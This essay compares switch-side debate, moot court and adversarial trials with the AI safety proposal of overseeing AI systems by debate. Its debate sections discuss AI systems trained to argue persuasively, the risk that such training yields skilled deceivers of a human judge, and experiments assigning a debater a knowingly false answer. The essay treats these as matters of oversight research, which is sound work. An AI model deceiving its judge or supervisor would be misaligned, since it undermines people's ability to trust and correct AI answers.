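# Arguing an assigned side: lessons from switch-side debate, moot court and adversarial trials for overseeing AI by debate

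## Who argues assigned positions, and under what rules?

An assigned position is a side of a question that a speaker has to defend, whatever they believe. School and university debaters argue assigned positions in competitions, and law students do so in moot court, a practice appeal in which they argue points of law before people acting as judges. Trial lawyers do something similar professionally. The judge knows that the speaker may not believe the position they are defending, but still has to assess how strong the arguments are.

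*In re Moot Court* (Dickerson, 2000) traces the arguing of hypothetical cases to the English Inns of Court in the fourteenth century, and American moot court to Harvard in 1820. More recently, the practice has drawn interest in AI safety, where some researchers want people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. One proposal is to have two such systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. When that idea appeared in 2018, people had a great deal of experience running such contests between humans but not much running them between machines.

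### Two kinds of competitive debate

The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) use the British Parliamentary format, and WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) contains the rules. Four teams of two take part. Two teams, called the Government or proposition, support the motion (the statement being debated), and the other two, called the Opposition, attack it. Senior judges write the motions and aim for topics with reasonable arguments on both sides, as the economists Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele explain in *Self-Persuasion* (2021), a study of four international tournaments. One of their examples is "This house regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement."

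The senior judges announce that motion fifteen minutes before the round, together with the draw, which gives every team its room and position. The draw is random, so a debater who has campaigned for free movement may have to argue against it. The two partners on each team prepare alone. They may not consult a coach or research the topic, and may use a phone only as a stopwatch.

Eight speeches of seven minutes follow, alternating between the sides. Opening Government defines the motion and makes the first case for it, and Opening Opposition responds and makes its own case. The two closing teams speak next, and each must add new arguments without contradicting its side's opening team. For example, if Opening Government has argued about wages in the richer countries, Closing Government might discuss the poorer countries that lost their doctors. The last speaker on each side sums up and may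 not add new arguments. Opponents can stand and offer a "point of information", an interjection of up to fifteen seconds, except in the first and last minute of a speech. Each speaker should accept at least one.

The judges then rank the teams from first to fourth. Teams on the same side prepare separately and also compete with each other. Bailey and Molyneaux (2005), in *Guide to Schools' Debating*, point out that the opening proposition team can win a debate in which the closing proposition team comes last. The ranking is therefore not a verdict on the motion. The judges assess how persuasive each team would be to an "ordinary intelligent voter", an imaginary newspaper reader with broad general knowledge, no expertise and no prior view of the topic. A judge who is an expert on European migration has to set aside most of that expertise.

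In British Parliamentary debate the motion changes every round, so nobody argues both sides of the same motion. In American policy debate, the same people argue for a proposition in some rounds and against it in others. Cindy Burgett's introduction to policy debate gives "switch-side debate" as another name for policy debate. High schools across the United States debate one resolution, the American word for a motion, for a whole school year. The 2026–27 resolution is that the federal government should establish national health insurance. NFHS (2026), the national federation of state high school associations, announced it after state associations and debate organisations chose it over a topic on nuclear weapons by 23 votes to 8.

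Tournament staff normally assign the sides. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026), each pair at the national tournament debates at least six rounds, and the organisers try to give it three on each side. A round has four opening speeches of eight minutes, each followed by three minutes of cross-examination, and then four rebuttals of five minutes. Each team also gets eight minutes of preparation time during the round. The affirmative team usually proposes a specific plan. According to MSDL's *Policy Debate*, a short guide from a state league, that team generally argues that the present situation does harm, that existing policy is inherently at odds with the plan, and that the plan would solve the harm.

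British Parliamentary speakers rely on facts they already know. Policy debaters have a season to do research, so they read published evidence aloud, naming at least the author and the year, and they must produce the source if an opponent asks for it.

Some formats give debaters a little choice. In Public Forum, another American event, the winner of a coin toss picks either the side or the speaking order, and the loser picks the other.

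### Moot court

A moot court competition starts with a "record", a bundle of papers about an invented case. It may contain the lower courts' opinions or just a narrative of the facts. One party, the petitioner, asks a higher court to overturn the lower court's decision, and the respondent defends it. Each team of two or three students has several weeks to write a brief for one party, typically 25 to 50 pages of legal argument. Either the team or the organisers choose which party it represents.

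In moot court, students mostly cannot choose which side to argue at the hearing. According to Dickerson, each student normally argues the side of the brief in one round ("on brief") and the opposite side in the next ("off brief"), so a team usually spends half its preliminary rounds as petitioner and half as respondent. Lawyers disagree about whether this is good training or a bad habit, and at least one competition lets teams keep a single side throughout.

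Each speaker has about fifteen minutes, and the two or three judges, most of them practising lawyers or sitting judges, can interrupt at any point. The student must stop, answer, and find a way back to a prepared argument. Dickerson compares this exchange to a conversation. Many teams rehearse three to five times a week for several weeks, answering rapid questions from colleagues, and afterwards look up the answers they did not know.

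Moot court organisers tell judges to ignore the legal merits of the case and to score advocates on their command of the law and the facts, skill in answering questions, organisation and manner. The brief, usually graded by different people, makes up 30 to 50 per cent of the total score. A team can therefore win with the side that would lose in a real court. Organisers want this because otherwise the assignment of sides would decide the competition.

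### Trials and appeals

Courts in England, the United States and many other countries follow an adversarial system, in which the opposing parties find and present the evidence and a neutral judge or jury decides the case. In an inquisitorial system, an official, usually a judge, leads the inquiry into the facts. A French investigating magistrate, for example, can question witnesses and commission expert reports before a serious criminal case reaches trial. Lawyers argue for their clients in both systems, but an inquisitorial court depends on them less for its facts.

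In an adversarial trial each side outlines its case and calls its witnesses, and the other side cross-examines them. The judge rules on which evidence the jury may hear. After the closing speeches the jury, or the judge sitting alone, decides what happened. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence falls short of the required standard. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries it and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than false. Debaters use the term more loosely than courts do. A National Speech & Debate Association briefing for judges of World Schools debate, another international format, gives both teams an equal burden.

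An appeal is narrower than a trial because the facts are largely fixed and the lawyers argue about whether the lower court made a mistake. Advocacy seems to matter less here than moot court might lead a student to expect. In *Wherefore Moot Court?*, Finneran (2017) reports that United States federal appeal courts heard oral argument in only 20.5 per cent of cases in 2015, about half the share of 1998. Judges' estimates of how often it changes their minds range from about 5 to 31 per cent of cases. Finneran, a federal prosecutor and moot-court coach, thinks the training is very valuable, so he has little reason to understate these figures. He thinks they are low because settled law and deference to the trial court decide most appeals before oral argument.

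Lawyers also differ from debaters in how they get their sides. A lawyer in private practice can usually turn a client down, and a prosecutor can decline to bring a weak charge. Others have less choice. Public defenders take the cases that come to them, and the cab-rank rule generally requires English barristers to accept work in their field. Many weak cases end in a settlement or guilty plea before trial. Unlike a side assigned at random, a lawyer's presence on one side can therefore be a faint clue to which side is right. Criminal courts tell jurors to disregard the most obvious clue, the state's decision to prosecute.

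### The proposal to oversee AI by debate

Oversight by debate supervises AI by having two AI systems argue opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). AI systems are commonly trained on human approval, and they reasoned that people cannot sensibly approve or reject work they cannot evaluate. But a person who misses a flaw in an answer may still recognise it once somebody points it out.

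In their game, two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to hear only the line of argument that both systems treat as decisive, not everything that could be said about the two places.

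Overseeing AI by debate depends on a claim that the three researchers stated openly and left for experiments to test: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth persuasively. Otherwise, the same training would produce skilled deceivers.

They backed the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Let H be a judge who can do only quick checks. Working alone, the judge answers a question q by computing H(q). With one helper who offers a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. Adding an opponent who may give any reply y extends this to questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size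 of the question, perfect players can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

For example, suppose one system states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent names that half. The first system then has to split that half in the same way. After enough splits, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and his co-authors were clear that this is an analogy, since it assumes perfect players and a judge who never makes mistakes.

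The one formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" used no language. The judge was a program that guessed handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. Two other programs saw the whole image, committed to different digits, one of them correct, and took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time, but this fell to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest program did not have to commit to a digit in advance. The debaters could reveal only real pixels, whereas debaters who use language can make false statements.

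Irving and colleagues called existing debates between people "a useful analogy". Legal argument interested them most, because in it experts explain details to judges and jurors who have no training in the subject. They thought that knowing when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates between machines. They also saw that the analogy is limited, because lawyers and debaters have to argue the side they are on, while the systems in their game choose their own answers, may choose the same one, and are not meant to have the job of fooling the judge.

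### Whether a correct answer exists

| Setting | Who assigns the side | Time to prepare | Source of facts | Who decides | By what standard | Is there a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Parliamentary debate | Random draw | 15 minutes | Speakers' general knowledge | Debate judges | Persuasiveness to an "ordinary intelligent voter" | None that anyone knows, for most motions |
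| Policy debate | Tournament staff; teams switch | A season, plus 8 minutes in the round | Published sources | Debate judges | The better case on the resolution | None that anyone knows, in most years |
| Moot court | Organisers; teams usually switch | Weeks | A fixed record | Lawyers or judges | Skill in advocacy | Usually an open point of law |
| Adversarial trial | Client and lawyer, or the court | Often months | Evidence from the parties | Judge or jury | The legal burden of proof | Yes on the facts, but the court has no way to look it up |
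| Oversight by debate | Nobody; each system picks its answer | No fixed time | Whatever the systems know or can show | A person, or a model of one | The most true, useful information | Yes, or at least a better and a worse one |

The last column matters most for applying lessons from the upper rows to the bottom one. Bailey and Molyneaux tell school debaters that a motion has no "correct" answer, and motion-setters work to keep it that way, because a motion with an obvious answer makes an unfair round. A panel's decision can show that one team argued better, but not that the judges believed something true, since there is nothing to check their belief against. A supervisor overseeing AI needs a true answer. If the question is whether software has a security hole, learning which system argued better helps only if the better argument tends to come with the right answer.

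Researchers who want to measure that tendency therefore need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Many have used human-proxy experiments, in which skilled people stand in for the AI systems to be overseen. Irving and colleagues sketched an early one in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each player may reveal a single pixel. Because people tend to be honest when left to themselves, the researchers suggested assigning the sides at random, so that one player has to lie. If even a determined liar loses, honesty is the winning strategy. The researchers played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult, which is encouraging, though telling cats from dogs is a very favorable test case.

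The honest side can win a debate even if the second debater didn't help the judge. To test for this, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. If judges are right as often after a consultancy as after a debate, the second debater hasn't made them more accurate.

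## Is it honest to argue for what you do not believe?

In many experiments on oversight by debate, someone has to defend an answer they know is wrong. Competitive debate is milder, because most motions have no known answer, but critics have still called it dishonest for more than a century. In *Words and Gestures in an Uncrowded Room*, a 1956 article about Harvard's debaters, Rivkin quotes one of them, Theodore Roosevelt, who complained that college debating aimed to get a speaker "to talk glibly on the side to which he is assigned", whatever he believed or ought to believe. Roosevelt wanted colleges to produce people with ardent convictions.

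### The China motion

American colleges began arguing publicly about this question in the autumn of 1954. The Speech Association of America had chosen as that year's college debate topic that the United States should diplomatically recognise China's communist government. The United States then recognised only the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and Senator Joseph McCarthy was still campaigning against suspected communists. Many tournaments made teams switch sides, so a college that entered one would have its students argue for recognition in about half their rounds.

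The military academies at West Point and Annapolis forbade their students to debate the recognition of communist China. *‘See It Now’ May Picture Winstead* (1954), from Wake Forest's student newspaper, gives their reasons. The Army said it kept cadets out of debates on such controversial subjects, especially where the country already had a policy. West Point offered to debate farm subsidies, but The New York Times pointed out that these were also controversial and a matter of national policy. The Navy objected to the affirmative in particular, saying that a student who argued for recognition would be upholding the communist "party line" and that people might misrepresent him. The Times asked whether the Navy thought Churchill's government, which recognised communist China, was following the party line too.

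Four state teachers' colleges in Nebraska also banned the topic. According to Time, the president of one said students should not "spend half their time arguing the Communist side."

Roanoke College in Virginia reportedly refused to argue the affirmative but was willing to argue the negative. It cited a letter from a member of Congress to a Duke University debater who had asked him for research material. The congressman hoped the student would not argue for recognition, because quotations from the student's speeches "may embarrass you for the rest of your life."

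Other colleges protested against the bans. Princeton's debate panel sent telegrams to the Secretary of State and the academies, comparing the bans to Kremlin methods. The Harvard Crimson's *Debating Danger* (1954) argued that even if only communists favoured recognition, refusing to argue the question was inexcusable. The Speech Association kept the topic.

Greene and Hicks note in *Debating Conviction*, a later history of the dispute, that people in 1954 argued mostly about free speech and said little about whether students should believe their own speeches. The congressman's letter comes close to that question, though. A student might argue for recognition only because he was assigned the affirmative, and years later somebody could quote the speech without mentioning the assignment.

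### Murphy's objection and the replies

Richard Murphy, a professor of speech, made the ethical case against having students argue both sides in a 1957 article, "The Ethics of Debating Both Sides". He held that debate is a form of public speaking, and that a "public statement is a public commitment". Suppose a student who thinks a policy would be a disaster argues for it in one round and against it in the next. By Murphy's standard, her first speech committed her to a view she rejects. Murphy was happy for students to study both sides, but thought they should decide where they stood before speaking in public. He also thought that practice in insincerity was bad for them.

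He objected to the requirement to switch sides. Greene and Hicks mention that some tournaments let a college send four debaters, two for each side, who kept their sides throughout. This format required equal numbers of affirmative and negative teams, but it let students argue what they believed.

Nicholas Cripe, a debate coach, replied in the same journal that year with an article called "Debating Both Sides in Tournaments Is Ethical". Defenders of the practice said that a tournament is a place to try out arguments, and that nobody there should take a speech as the speaker's testimony. A witness who testifies that the light was red offers their own word as the reason to believe it, whereas a debater offers reasons that the judge can assess without knowing what the debater thinks. One of the Harvard students Rivkin interviewed said, "You don't adopt a set of beliefs that you don't accept",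 and explained that debaters just try to understand the argument and restate it coherently. Judges at Harvard's debates with Yale and Princeton had instructions to ignore the merits of the side and score the speakers' skill.

This is a good answer to the charge of lying to the judge, but it is less clear why anyone should want students to argue for what they do not believe. Douglas Ehninger offered a reason in 1958 by treating debate as a way of investigating a question. If debate is an investigation, each side needs a capable speaker, even when no sincere one is available.

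In 1966 Dennis Day said that students ought to argue against their convictions. As Greene and Hicks summarise him, Day thought the real danger to democracy came from "true believers" who gain power. A democracy should decide after hearing every position in full, so it needs people who can state convictions they don't share. Practising this makes students less attached to their own opinions and more committed to debate as a way of deciding.

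John Stuart Mill would have doubted part of this. In *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote that a person should hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", because believers defend them in earnest. Wanting to win gives a debater with an assigned position some of the same drive, but the debater may choose arguments that judges like over the ones believers find convincing. A Catholic might not recognise much of an atheist's defence of the papacy. Day's argument therefore supports assigning advocates where believers are absent or afraid to speak, as supporters of recognition were in 1954, better than it supports replacing believers who are willing to speak.

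Much of the modern case for switch-side debate comes from Star Muir's 1993 defence of it. *Policy Debate Training*, a 2020 conference paper by Steiner and Panetta from the University of Georgia, draws on Muir to argue that debaters learn to make the best case the facts allow. It adds that students who always argue the same side come to identify with it, and see the other side only as something to discredit. It also points out that an assigned side leaves some freedom. In policy debate, a student assigned to oppose a plan for legalising recreational drugs can propose a different way of legalising them. A student who favours legalisation could therefore oppose the plan without saying anything insincere.

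The practice is much older than debate tournaments. Greek teachers of rhetoric called it *dissoi logoi*, or opposed speeches, and an anonymous Greek text of that name, from around 400 BC, argues both sides of a series of questions. The writer observes, for example, that illness is bad for the sick but good for doctors. *Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science* (Mitchell, 2010) traces the idea to Protagoras and describes its purpose as stimulating critical thinking. It also reports that United States government agencies have used structured debates in intelligence assessment and policy planning. In 2008, for example, college debaters argued about water policy at the Environmental Protection Agency, and the agency said afterwards that their arguments had been useful, according to Steiner and Panetta. An official watching such a debate wants to hear the arguments and has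 no reason to care what the debaters privately believe.

### Does the training teach detachment?

Greene and Hicks criticised this line of defence in 2005. They agreed with Day that switch-side debate moves a student's conviction from particular beliefs to the procedure of debating, but they didn't think the procedure was politically neutral. During the Cold War, Americans pointed to free debate as proof that their society was better than the Soviet one, so students who learned to love debate were also absorbing a particular kind of liberal politics.

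Greene and Hicks give the example of a student with strong views on abortion, who first has to put those views aside to argue well, and then has to care about the game. They compare this to the detachment of professional analysts, who gain authority by presenting their judgements as impartial. Few people learn that kind of detachment, and it has long been a sign of social class. Greene and Hicks worry that the training allows only one picture of democracy, in which the good citizen stands back from their own convictions, but they don't conclude that students should argue only what they believe.

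In 2007 Eric English and several co-authors replied that arguing both sides breaks down "us versus them" thinking, and so protects people against fundamentalism. Greene and Hicks answered that this account does not clearly separate conviction from fundamentalism. They have a point, because someone can be certain that torture is wrong without being a fanatic, and it's not obvious that arguing for torture would improve them. But their claim about class rests on history and social theory. Testing whether debating makes people more detached would require comparing debaters with similar students who never debated.

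More recent critics have complained that switch-side debate is harder on some students than on others. Lawrence Grandpre, whose work Greene and Hicks discuss, objects that policy debaters use black suffering as a reason for or against a plan in order to win a round. White students may use black radical writers against black opponents. Some teams now refuse to defend the resolution and argue about debate itself instead. Defenders of switch-side debate reply that this lets a team shield its own convictions from challenge, which the exercise was meant to prevent. Both complaints seem partly reasonable. Arguing the other side is much easier for a student with nothing at stake, but the exercise wouldn't do much to test students' convictions if each team could opt out.

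### The lawyer's version

Lawyers have faced the same charge for much longer. In 1768 James Boswell, a young advocate, asked Samuel Johnson whether it was dishonest to feign warmth for a client's cause. Johnson thought not, since "Everybody knows you are paid for affecting warmth for your client".

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their own rules, state that representing a client "does not constitute an endorsement" of the client's political, economic, social or moral views. They also forbid a lawyer at trial to give a personal opinion on whether a cause is just or a defendant guilty. A defence lawyer can tell the jury that the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt, but can't say "I believe this man is innocent," because that would be testimony on which the lawyer can't be cross-examined.

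English barristers have a further protection in the cab-rank rule, named after the taxi driver who must take the next passenger in the queue. A self-employed barrister must accept a case in their field if they are free and the fee is proper, whatever they think of the client or the client's guilt. Thomas Erskine gave the classic argument for the rule in 1792, when he defended Thomas Paine on a charge of seditious libel and lost a royal appointment for doing so. Erskine said that an advocate who turns down a defendant because the case looks bad is acting as the judge before the trial has begun.

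The cab-rank rule also makes it more believable that representing a client is not endorsement, since a barrister who could not refuse a case reveals little by appearing in it. Under the American rule, the public is supposed to read nothing into the representation, even though the lawyer usually chose to take the case.

Neither system lets lawyers argue anything they like. Under the Model Rules, a claim needs a non-frivolous basis in law and fact, though a good-faith argument for changing the law is enough. Criminal defence lawyers have more freedom, because they may make the prosecution prove every element of its case even if they have no competing account. Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour, which forbids them from knowingly stating falsehoods. Debaters have no close equivalent of the rule against frivolous claims, apart from the care taken in choosing motions.

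### When the defence fails

Debaters and lawyers rely on the same defence. The listener knows why the speaker is on that side, so does not mistake the speech for the speaker's own opinion. An opponent of similar ability is also there to supply whatever the speaker leaves out.

If the listener doesn't know the side was assigned, Murphy is right. People reasonably treat a speaker's apparent belief as evidence, particularly if the speaker seems well informed. Suppose a doctor writes a newspaper article praising a drug and does not mention that the manufacturer commissioned it. Every sentence may be accurate, but readers will think an independent doctor weighed the evidence and favoured the drug. The congressman's letter described a similar problem, except that the person hiding the assignment would be whoever later quoted the student.

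Knowing that a debater was assigned her side protects listeners only from mistaking her argument for her opinion. If she invents a statistic, a judge who knows about the assignment may still believe it. The defence that sides are assigned therefore covers arguing for a conclusion you reject, but not inventing facts to support it.

The second condition fails when the opponent is missing or much weaker. The listener then knows that the case is one-sided but doesn't know what has been left out. A judge who distrusts a lawyer, for example, still can't infer that there was a second contract. Courts therefore require a lawyer to disclose unfavourable facts when the other side is absent from a hearing. A large gap in skill causes a similar problem. Rivkin reports that Harvard's team won 81 per cent of its 215 debates in one year, and it can't have drawn the better side that often. This does no harm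 in a tournament, because nobody decides whether to recognise China based on the result, but in a trial someone may go to prison because of it.

Consultancy lacks the second condition by design. The judge may know that the expert could be defending a wrong answer, but has to find the flaw alone. Experiments that assign one debater the wrong answer go further than a court would, because that debater may have to say things they know are false. The judge has agreed to this and knows that one debater may be lying, so the experiment is honest. But a supervisor would be in the newspaper reader's position if they relied on an AI system's answer without knowing that the system had been assigned a side.

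Murphy's worry about what the practice does to the speaker still applies even when both conditions hold. Boswell shared it and asked Johnson whether a lawyer might keep pretending among friends. Johnson replied that a man paid to tumble on his hands doesn't go on doing so when he should be walking on his feet. Later studies of debaters' beliefs suggest that Johnson was too confident.

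## How does a practised advocate build a case for an assigned side?

An advocate does most of the work of arguing an assigned side before the public performance that Boswell and Johnson were discussing. Somebody else has chosen the conclusion, and the advocate has to find a case for it that will survive an opponent's attack. A debater may have fifteen minutes for this and a lawyer several months, but they do many of the same things. The motion regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, from a tournament that Schwardmann and colleagues studied, is a good example because a sensible person could take either side.

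### What each side has to prove

Advocates begin by working out what their side must prove, because a good argument for something else won't help them win. The WUDC manual calls this a team's burden. For example, if the motion is to prioritise law-abiding citizens for vaccination in major epidemics, the Government teams have to defend that priority only during major epidemics, and they don't have to show that criminals should get no vaccines. Opponents often try to give a team extra burdens like these, so debaters learn to notice them.

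A team also needs to know how much it has to prove. The National Speech & Debate Association's *WS Judge Guide*, written for World Schools debate, says the proposition should generally show that a motion is true in a significant majority of cases. The opposition has to show that it is untrue in a significant minority, so a single counterexample is not enough.

DebateCraft, an online guide to British Parliamentary debate, advises debaters to argue motions that begin "This house regrets" by comparing the real world with one in which the regretted event never happened. If the motion regrets free movement in the EU, the Government teams have to show that Europe would be better off if the EU had never given its citizens the right to live and work in other member states. They don't have to propose abolishing that right today, since abolishing it could make things worse even if granting it was a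 mistake.

Much then depends on what would have happened without free movement, which the motion doesn't specify. Before free movement, governments recruited foreign workers through agreements with particular countries, as West Germany did with Italy in 1955. Both teams need a view on whether Europe would have kept relying on such agreements.

### Choosing what to argue about

A practised advocate then lists the best arguments for both sides, starting with the opponent's. A team that starts with its own may build the whole case on a point with an obvious rebuttal. Here, a Government team would expect the Opposition to say that migrants earned much more abroad and moved with full legal rights instead of depending on an employer's permit. The Government's own best arguments are probably that poorer countries lost doctors and other trained workers, and that voters who could not limit immigration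 turned against the EU.

The team would also think of other arguments, such as ones about crowded housing, but drop most of them, because WUDC judges give no credit for the number of arguments. Finneran thinks learning to choose among arguments is the main thing moot court adds to a legal education, because ordinary law classes train students to spot every issue in a case but not to decide which ones to use, or in what order.

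Next the advocate decides which of the opponent's claims to contest. In another WUDC example, the motion is that assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy. The Opposition argues that assassination breaks international law. The Government could dispute that, but it can also agree and argue that illegal acts are sometimes legitimate. If it agrees, the Opposition gains nothing by giving more detail about the law and has to explain why illegality matters.

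In a debate on free movement, both sides can concede a point and still argue their case. The Government can accept that migrants did well but argue about the people they left behind. The Opposition can accept that hospitals in poorer countries lost staff but argue that the staff would have left anyway.

Opening Government can also use definitions to narrow the debate, within limits. It may say that the debate is mainly about people who move for work, and set aside retired people and exchange students, but it may not restrict the debate to doctors. Debaters would call that a "squirrel", a definition so narrow that it leaves out most of what the motion covers.

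The teams can also argue about the standard for judging the outcome. In his 2014 training notes for school debaters, Snider uses the motion that Shakespeare is the world's greatest writer, and tells them to list criteria that define "greatest writer" and then show that Shakespeare meets them. In the free movement debate, the Government wants judges to care most about people who had no say in the change, while the Opposition wants them to care most about the freedom to choose where to live. WUDC judges are supposed to decide between these standards on the arguments they hear, rather than simply apply their own.

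### One explanation that fits the awkward facts

Trial lawyers try to reduce a case to a "theory of the case", a single account of what happened and why their client should win. A good one explains the facts that the other side will rely on. Suppose the police find a man's fingerprint on the window of a burgled house, and he ran away when they came to question him. The account that he cleaned those windows the week before, and ran because he had an unpaid fine, fits both facts, and his lawyer can look for evidence of the cleaning job and the fine. A claim that he was never there would not fit the fingerprint.

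Having one account also stops an advocate from making arguments that undermine each other. A lawyer may argue that the client wasn't at the scene or, failing that, acted in self-defence, but a jury that hears both arguments may believe neither. If two arguments contradict each other, WUDC judges can disregard both.

In the free movement debate, the Government's theory might be that the EU opened its labour market while wages still differed widely between countries, so poorer countries trained workers for richer ones and nobody could slow the process down. The migrants' gains are awkward for the Government, but they fit this theory, in which so many people left because they had so much to gain.

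The Opposition might say that doctors and bankers could always get visas, and that free movement gave builders and carers the same choice. The shortage of doctors is awkward for its case, but it can say that the doctors who left would have gone to Germany or the United States anyway.

### The arguments and the replies

"Free movement caused a brain drain" is only a claim. To make it an argument, a debater has to explain how that happens, give evidence and say why it matters. The debater might explain that Romanian hospitals can't match German pay, and that doctors can move quickly because EU countries automatically recognise each other's basic medical training. Romania then gets little back for the training it paid for. As evidence, the debater can point out that thousands of doctors left Romania after it joined the EU in 2007. Their leaving matters because patients in poor rural districts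 can't follow the doctors abroad.

The best reply is that rich countries were already recruiting doctors worldwide. Britain kept hiring many doctors from India long after it ended free entry for Commonwealth citizens in 1962. The Government can answer that doctors from outside the EU generally had to pass extra exams and get visas, and that even a modest obstacle keeps some people at home.

The Government's other argument is political. A member state could not cap the number of workers arriving from other member states, so voters could insist on a cap only by voting to leave the EU, as many British voters did in 2016. The EU lost one of its largest members, and British citizens no longer had an automatic right to work in any remaining member state except Ireland. The Opposition's best reply is that free movement was not the real source of voters' anger. Immigration to Britain from outside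 the EU rose sharply after free movement ended, and voters kept complaining about it. The Government would answer that voters could at least blame, and replace, a government with the power to change the rules.

For the Opposition, the simplest argument is that people who moved became much better off. A Polish builder who went to Ireland in 2004 could earn several times as much as at home, send money back and perhaps return with savings. The Government will say that Ireland could have admitted him with a work permit, so free movement made a difference only for workers who would not have got one. That is a good reply, but Germany and Austria used temporary rules to restrict most eastern European workers until 2011, which suggests that they would not have been generous with permits.

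The Opposition can add that free movement protected workers. A migrant whose permit is tied to one employer may have to leave the country if they quit, whereas an EU citizen can stay and find another job. The Government's best reply is that rich countries could have given permit holders the same protection without opening their borders. The Opposition would concede this but answer that those countries seldom did so.

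Debaters prepare as many of these exchanges as they have time for, partly because an unanswered argument normally counts for the side that made it. They also work from memory. An economist might dispute several of the factual claims above, but the judges would normally leave it to the other team to challenge them.

Most of the arguments survive the debate in some form, so the closing speakers compare them. They usually ask how likely and how large each effect is, and when it happens. The Government would say that a patient without a doctor loses more than a builder gains from higher pay, and that a country needs a decade to train a replacement specialist. The Opposition would say that millions of people benefited as soon as they moved, and that some of the losses shrink as emigrants come home.

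On these four arguments, the Opposition probably has the easier task when weighing the benefits against the losses. The main benefit it claims is close to certain, since few people would move abroad and stay there if it made them worse off. The Government has to show that free movement caused the losses, which means winning the argument about what would have happened without free movement.

### What changes in a legal brief

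A lawyer writing an appeal brief goes through most of the same steps, but courts have already settled some things that debaters argue about, including how much it takes to win. The standard of review determines how far an appeal court must defer to the court below. Finneran explains that American appeal judges overturn a finding of fact only for "clear error", meaning they are firmly convinced it was a mistake. They give trial judges wide discretion over how to run a trial, but decide pure questions of law afresh. Even when they find an error, they reverse only if it was serious enough to matter. In the decade before 2017, federal appeal courts reversed in about 7 to 9 per cent of cases.

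The standard of review therefore affects how lawyers describe a mistake. Suppose a trial court decides that a delivery driver was not an employee. The driver's lawyer would want to argue that the court used the wrong legal test for employment, because then the appeal judges owe it no deference. The company's lawyer would argue that the court used the right test and weighed the evidence, and that the driver merely dislikes the result.

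Lawyers use precedents where debaters use general knowledge. A lawyer whose side benefits from an earlier decision argues that the two cases are alike in the ways that mattered to the earlier court. The opponent tries to "distinguish" the earlier case by finding a difference that undermines the reason for its rule. In 1973, for example, the United States Supreme Court allowed police to search a cigarette packet found on a man they had arrested. When the government relied on that decision in 2014 to defend searches of arrested people's phones, the defence lawyers argued that a phone holds a record of someone's whole life. The Court agreed and ruled that police generally need a warrant to search one.

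Lawyers disagree about what to do with a precedent or fact that hurts their side. Professional rules require an American lawyer to disclose a directly opposed decision from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side hasn't, but leave much else to the lawyer's judgement. Stanchi's *Playing with Fire* (2008) mentions a 1972 survey in which 93 per cent of Washington lawyers said they would not disclose adverse authority that their opponent had missed. One theory of jury trials supports withholding harmful information, on the grounds that jurors assume a lawyer is presenting the best possible case. If a woman suing for discrimination volunteered that her previous employer had fired her, jurors would think the firing must be important.

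The opposing view is that a damaging point sways listeners less if they have already heard it along with an answer. Stanchi, a law professor, reviewed the psychological research and found that it mostly supports this view. Advocates generally do better to raise the problem early and deal with it thoroughly, though Stanchi says those with no good rebuttal may do better to say nothing. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, by Dolnik, Case and Williams, reports an experiment with mock jurors in which revealing damaging evidence first reduced its effect even when the lawyer did nothing to play it down. This result is evidence against the theory that disclosure makes a fact look worse, though mock jurors may not react as appeal judges do.

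Advocates also take special care with the opening pages of a brief. In *The Power of Priming in Legal Advocacy* (2010), Stanchi argues that these pages shape how a judge reads everything that follows. Her example is Pete Rose, an American baseball star banned for betting on games. Suppose a rule keeps out of the Hall of Fame anyone who "tarnished the game". Rose's lawyer could discuss players who took steroids or fixed matches before quoting the rule, so that betting seems minor by comparison.

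Stanchi also reports that readers use a story's theme to fill in missing details, and later remember those details as part of the story. A strong theory of the case may therefore persuade a judge of facts that nobody proved. But the evidence on priming is weaker than it looked in 2010. Stanchi cites a study in which reading words about old age made people walk more slowly, a result that other researchers later failed to reproduce. She herself called for more studies in legal settings.

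### Practising against sceptics

An advocate who has worked on a case for months may no longer notice its weak points. Lawyers preparing for the United States Supreme Court therefore hold practice arguments, or moots. The best-known programme is run by Georgetown University's Supreme Court Institute. According to its *October Term 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the institute held 72 moots that term, covering all 65 cases the Court heard. It normally helps whichever side asks first, and tosses a coin if both ask within two days of the Court taking the case.

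*Dress Rehearsal* (Langlois, 2005) describes how these moots work. About five experienced lawyers and professors read the briefs and the main precedents, often hundreds of pages, and then question the advocate for up to an hour. Another hour of discussion follows. The organisers schedule the moot about a week before the real hearing. If it were any later, the panel would hold back because the advocate would have no time to repair the argument.

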